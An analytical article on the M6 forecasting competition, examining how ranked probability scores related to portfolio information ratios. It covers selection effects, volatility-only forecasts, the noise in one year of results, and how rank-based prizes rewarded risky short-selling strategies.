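The organisers scored the probabilities with the ranked probability score (RPS), a squared-error measure for ordered categories. Let $F_j$ be the forecast probability that an asset finishes in fifth $j$ or lower, counting from the worst, and let $Q_j$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Then

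$$\text{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2,$$

averaged over assets and rounds. Lower is better, and a near miss costs less than a bad one. If an asset finishes in the top fifth, a forecaster who was certain of the fifth just below scores 0.2, and one who was certain of the bottom fifth scores 0.8. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 20 per cent, which scores 0.16.

For the portfolios, the contest used its own version of the information ratio,

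$$\text{IR}=\frac{\sum_t r_t}{s},$$

where $r_t$ is the portfolio's log return on day $t$ and $s$ is the standard deviation of those daily returns. The preprint calls this ratio annualised, but the formula divides a whole year's return by one day's standard deviation, so the numbers look enormous. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, count 238 trading days in the contest. Dividing the contest's IR by about 15 therefore gives an ordinary annual Sharpe ratio with a risk-free rate of zero. The benchmark portfolio, which held all 100 assets in equal amounts, had an IR of 0.453, or a Sharpe ratio of about 0.03.

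### Almost no correlation

Across the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the benchmark's, the correlation between RPS and IR was 0.04. Of all 163 teams, 38 had a better RPS than the benchmark, 47 had a better IR, and 11 had both. If the two results were unrelated, the expected number with both would be $38\times47/163$, or about 11.

The most accurate team had an RPS of 0.1565, only 2.2 per cent below the benchmark forecast's 0.16. Some teams did far worse than the benchmark, which raised the average RPS to 0.179.

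One figure in the preprint's introduction suggests a stronger relationship. It is an R-squared of 0.099 between teams' ranks in the two challenges, which means a rank correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative. The preprint does not make clear which teams this covers. If it includes teams that copied the benchmark, they could account for some of the correlation, because the benchmark ranked fairly high on both measures.

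### The correlation of 0.7 among the top teams

Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the teams by the average of their ranks in the two challenges. The correlation was 0.7 among the top 20 per cent (about 28 teams) and 0.12 among the top 5 per cent (about seven teams). With seven teams, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so 0.12 is not evidence for or against a link.

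The 0.7 is hard to interpret because its sign is unclear. A good RPS is low and a good IR is high, so if accurate teams also invest well, the raw scores should have a negative correlation. The organisers treat 0.7 as a sign that accurate forecasts went with efficient portfolios. That is right only if they reversed the sign of RPS first, and they do not say whether they did. (For a correlation as small as 0.04, it makes no difference.)

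Choosing teams by combined rank also creates a negative correlation between their forecasting and investment ranks, because a team that is mediocre on one measure can reach the top group only by doing very well on the other. If the two ranks were unrelated across all teams, they would have a correlation of about -0.5 within the top 20 per cent by combined rank, so the better forecasters in that group would tend to be the worse investors.

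If the organisers used RPS without reversing it, this effect would appear as a positive correlation, and much of the 0.7 could come from how they chose the group. If they did reverse it, accuracy and investment results must have agreed strongly enough among these teams to outweigh the effect, which would be surprising because the correlation across all teams was close to zero.

### A good score for predicting volatility

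RPS may have measured the wrong kind of accuracy for choosing investments. A volatile asset is more likely than a quiet one to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, so a team could improve its score without any idea which assets would do well. Suppose half of the assets are volatile and half are quiet, with these true probabilities:

| | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | RPS of benchmark | RPS of true probabilities |
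|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile asset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| Quiet asset | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.132 | 0.127 |
| Average | | | | | | 0.160 | 0.155 |

A forecaster who knows these probabilities beats the benchmark by 3.1 per cent, more than the winner of the forecasting challenge did. But every asset has the same expected rank, so the forecasts give no reason to buy one and sell another. They could still help an investor limit risk.

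Two of the most successful teams describe their forecasts similarly. Vilar came eighth in forecasting, with an RPS of 0.1573. The method, described in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), mostly averaged how often shares, ETFs and each individual asset had finished in each fifth. Vilar calls the forecasting performance "largely non-actionable" because the gains came from symmetric probabilities like those in the table.

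*Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes the entry that won the combined prize, placing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. Staněk attributes his neural network's good RPS entirely to predicting volatility. Before the contest, he tried several ways of turning the probabilities into portfolios, and all failed on past data. In rounds five to seven, he picked ten assets to sell short using the difference between each asset's predicted chances of ranking in the lowest and highest fifths. These picks did no better than a random choice.

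### Portfolios that ignored the forecasts

The lack of correlation could also have a simpler explanation: many teams did not use their forecasts to invest. Oracle's team, which came second in the contest's third quarter, approached forecasting and investing separately, according to the company's blog post *M6 the forecasting equivalent of ImageNet*.

Makridakis and colleagues measured how closely each team's portfolio followed its forecasts. They multiplied each asset's weight by the team's five probabilities for that asset, one for each fifth of the return ranking, and averaged the results across assets to show how much money the team placed on each fifth. They then correlated those five amounts with the numbers 1 to 5, ordered from lowest returns to highest. A team that bought the assets it expected to do well and sold the others short would score close to 1.

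Of the 136 teams they classified, 39 scored at least 0.75 and another 20 scored at least 0.5. Nineteen had a weak connection, 42 had practically none, and 16 tended to bet against their own forecasts. Even the higher scores are weak evidence that a team used its forecasts, because five pairs of unrelated numbers would score at least 0.5 about a fifth of the time.

Teams whose portfolios followed their forecasts most closely tended to get better investment results than teams whose portfolios were unrelated to their forecasts or went against them. But teams with a weak connection did about as well as those with the closest, and the results of all the groups overlapped widely. The closely connected teams also included some with the worst forecasts, and a portfolio that closely follows a bad forecast is likely to lose money.

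### Rebuilding the portfolios from the forecasts

To find out what the forecasts could have earned, the organisers built new portfolios from them. They calculated each asset's expected rank from a team's probabilities, combined it with their own estimates of risk, and chose the weights that maximised the expected Sharpe ratio. They then grouped the entries in each round by the rank correlation between the expected ranks and the actual returns. The table gives the median information ratio for each group, this time on an ordinary annual scale. For the last column, the organisers aimed for at least as much risk as the team had taken, though the portfolios often carried less.

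| Correlation of forecasts with returns | Team's own portfolio | Rebuilt | Rebuilt with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.24 | -1.4 | -3.2 | -2.8 |
| -0.08 | -0.8 | -1.4 | -1.2 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

When a portfolio follows the forecasts, more accurate forecasts lead to better results if accuracy is measured by how well they rank the assets. A good ranked probability score (RPS) doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since a symmetric forecast of volatility can have a good RPS and a rank correlation of zero. The teams' own portfolios show a weaker version of the same pattern, so their investments were at least partly related to their forecasts.

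However, the organisers measured the rank correlation on the same returns that the portfolios earned, so the pattern would appear even if no team had any skill, as with Acar's hit rates.

The organisers partly avoided this problem in their results for the top ten teams in each challenge, because they grouped those teams by their scores for the whole contest.

| | Own portfolios, mean | Rebuilt, mean | Own portfolios, median | Rebuilt, median |
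|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most accurate teams | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ten best investors | 2.05 | 0.65 | 1.15 | -0.12 |

The best investors would have done much worse by following their own forecasts, so their success must have come from something else, such as other information or luck. The most accurate forecasters would have done somewhat better by following theirs, though the median rose by only 0.13. Makridakis and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that small gains in accuracy can be valuable. But the portfolios rebuilt from the forecasts also used the organisers' estimates of risk, which alone could have improved the results.

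Both explanations have some support. Many teams did not use their forecasts, but the accounts from Staněk and Vilar suggest that the most accurate teams would have gained little by using them. A cleaner test would be to rebuild every team's portfolio by the same rule and correlate the results with both RPS and a measure of directional accuracy.

### One year of results

A single year is too short to tell good investors from lucky ones, because the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over one year is about 1. Among the 148 teams with original portfolios, the contest's IR had a standard deviation of 9.8, equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.66. This spread is smaller than the standard error because the teams held many of the same assets and so tended to gain and lose together.

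This much noise would hide even a strong relationship between accuracy and skill. Suppose the teams' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if RPS ranked the teams perfectly by true Sharpe ratio, its correlation with the observed results would be at most about $0.2/0.66$, or 0.3.

Schneider and colleagues estimated each team's alpha relative to seven market and hedge-fund indices. Alpha was positive for 58 of 161 teams and reached 29.8 per cent a year, but none of the positive values was statistically significant.

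In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. The p-value was 0.926, which gives no reason to reject equal skill. Simulated teams that picked their positions at random produced results just as extreme. The 99th percentile of their information ratios averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real contest.

The same caution applies to methods that researchers tested on the contest's data afterwards. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports an IR of 5.045 from optimising portfolio weights directly, compared with an average of -3.421 for the teams. An IR of 5.045 converts to an ordinary Sharpe ratio of about 0.34, which is well within one standard error of zero.

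### Prizes for rank

The prizes also gave teams a reason to choose portfolios with poor expected returns. Only the top few places won money, so finishing last was no worse than finishing in the middle. About three-quarters of the teams' positions were long, so a team that sold short would finish near the top or the bottom rather than close to most other teams.

Staněk worked out the best strategy for a team that cares only about finishing first. The team starts with mostly short positions. If it gets ahead, it switches to long positions so that its rivals cannot easily overtake it, and if it falls far behind, it sells short more heavily. In his simulations, a team using this strategy won 1.9 per cent of the time, about three times as often as a typical team. However, its average IR was -6.8, compared with 3.0 for the typical team.

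The real results fit this pattern. Teams with an unusually high share of short positions were common at both ends of the rankings. The half of the teams that held larger shares of short positions took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarterly rankings and the full-year ranking. According to the 2024 preprint, this half was about ten times as likely as the other half to reach the top ten. The abstract of the published version, Staněk (2025), says "more than eight times as likely" to secure a top rank.

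The scoring formula also favoured teams that invested less. Volatility lowers log returns, so a team could raise its IR slightly by investing only the minimum 25 per cent and keeping the rest in cash. Staněk estimates the gain at about 0.07 a round for an equally weighted portfolio. Over twelve rounds, that would lift the benchmark's IR from 0.45 to about 1.3 without any skill in choosing assets. Vilar ranked 36th out of 163 with roughly that score.

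Staněk used both tactics. He invested the minimum throughout, and in round eight, with his combined rank slipping, he sold all 100 assets short. The benchmark portfolio lost 7.3 per cent in that round, and he climbed the rankings. He then bought all 100 assets for the remaining four rounds to protect his position. He estimates that betting against the other teams this way raised the chance of a top-20 place in the investment challenge from 12 per cent to at most 19 per cent. He attributes his final rank mainly to luck.
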